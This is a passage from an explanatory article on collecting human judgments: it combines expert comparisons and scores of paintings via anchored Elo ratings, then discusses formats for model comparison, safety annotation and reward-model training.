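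Scores look better when time is considered. The ranking from one expert's comparisons had a correlation of 0.860 with the ranking from all five experts' comparisons. The ranking from three experts' scores had a correlation of 0.910 with the ranking from all five experts' scores. On average, one expert spent about seven hours comparing, while three experts spent about 1.4 hours in total scoring. The two correlations aren't directly comparable, because they use different final rankings and three experts contribute more to a five-expert ranking than one does. Still, getting a stable order might have taken less expert time with more scorers.

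### Combining the two sets of judgments

Zhao and colleagues used the comparisons to order the paintings and a few of the scores to set the level. They did this separately for each category and quality, except for part of the last step:

1. They looked for two paintings at each of the levels 2, 3 and 4, choosing those whose scores the experts disagreed about least. These paintings became the anchors. Some groups had too few suitable paintings, so the number of anchors ranged from three to six.
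2. They gave every painting a rating of 1,500 and updated the ratings with Elo. The winner of each comparison gained points and the loser lost them, with larger changes for more surprising results.
3. After each pass through the comparisons, they moved each anchor 15% of the way back toward a target rating based on its score. For example, an anchor with a target of 1,900 that had drifted to 1,800 would move to 1,815. Neighboring score levels had targets 400 points apart. They repeated this for 150 passes.
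4. They converted each final rating q to the original scale with the formula score = 1 + 4 × sigmoid(a × q + b). They chose a and b to fit the anchors from all the groups, so that a 4 would mean about the same thing in each group. The formula keeps every score between 1 and 5.

To check the result, they replaced Elo with a version of Bradley–Terry that allows ties. The two methods' scores differed by an average of 0.157 points with anchors and 0.282 without them. The methods produced nearly the same ranking either way, with a correlation above 0.99.

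This agreement shows that the choice of fitting method made little difference, but not that the final scores are right. Both methods used the same comparisons and anchors, so any mistake in those would affect both. Low disagreement about an anchor also doesn't prove its score is valid. The researchers also chose the 400-point spacing partly because it made the two methods agree.

Applying this to language model outputs would take more work. The experts could compare any two paintings in a category, so a few anchors set the level for all 50. Annotators normally compare only answers to the same prompt, so each prompt would need its own anchor. Comparing two long answers also takes far longer than comparing two paintings, which took the typical expert less than 30 seconds.

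### Choosing a format for three tasks

Side-by-side comparison is a good choice for a developer who wants to know which of two similar models gives better answers, because only the order matters. If the better model wins 55% of the time, the developer needs about 800 comparisons for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Using 800 different prompts is better than judging 100 prompts eight times each, because a model's lead can vary from prompt to prompt.

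If the same annotator scored both answers and the difference between the scores was no noisier than a direct comparison, about 500 pairs would be enough, since the difference also shows how much better one answer is. If score differences are more than about 25% noisier than direct comparisons, comparisons need fewer pairs. A small pilot can measure how much noisier they are. The developer should randomize which model appears on the left and check whether the winning model still leads when the two answers are about equally long.

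Deciding whether an answer is safe enough to release requires a fixed standard, so annotators should judge each answer alone against written criteria. Reference answers just above and just below the cutoff would help them apply the standard. Suppose each annotator misses 20% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. If three annotators judge each answer and one flag is enough to hold it back, together they miss 0.8% of unsafe answers but hold back 14% of safe ones. An expert can then review the flagged answers. This calculation assumes that the annotators' mistakes are independent. If none of them knows that two drugs interact dangerously, adding annotators with the same gap won't help, and the developer needs a specialist or a source to check against.

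Training a reward model on long answers calls for both scoring and comparing. Suppose a prompt takes one minute to read and each answer takes four. The annotator could read the first answer and score it from 1 to 7 before the second one appears, then choose the better answer and say how much better it is. If scoring takes 20 seconds, it adds only about 4% to the nine minutes of reading. The software should randomize which answer appears first.

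The reward model could then train on both judgments by minimizing

−log sigmoid(r_preferred − r_rejected) + λ × (a × r_first + b − score)²

The first part trains the model to order outputs correctly, and the second sets the overall level of the rewards, which the comparisons don't determine. Here a and b convert rewards to points on the scale, and λ controls how much the scores count.

This design still needs a pilot, because annotators may defend their first score when they make the comparison. The pilot could also test whether the strength labels improve the reward model, since the evidence for them is mixed. The developer should check the finished language model with both isolated ratings and comparisons, so that the test doesn't favor the training format.
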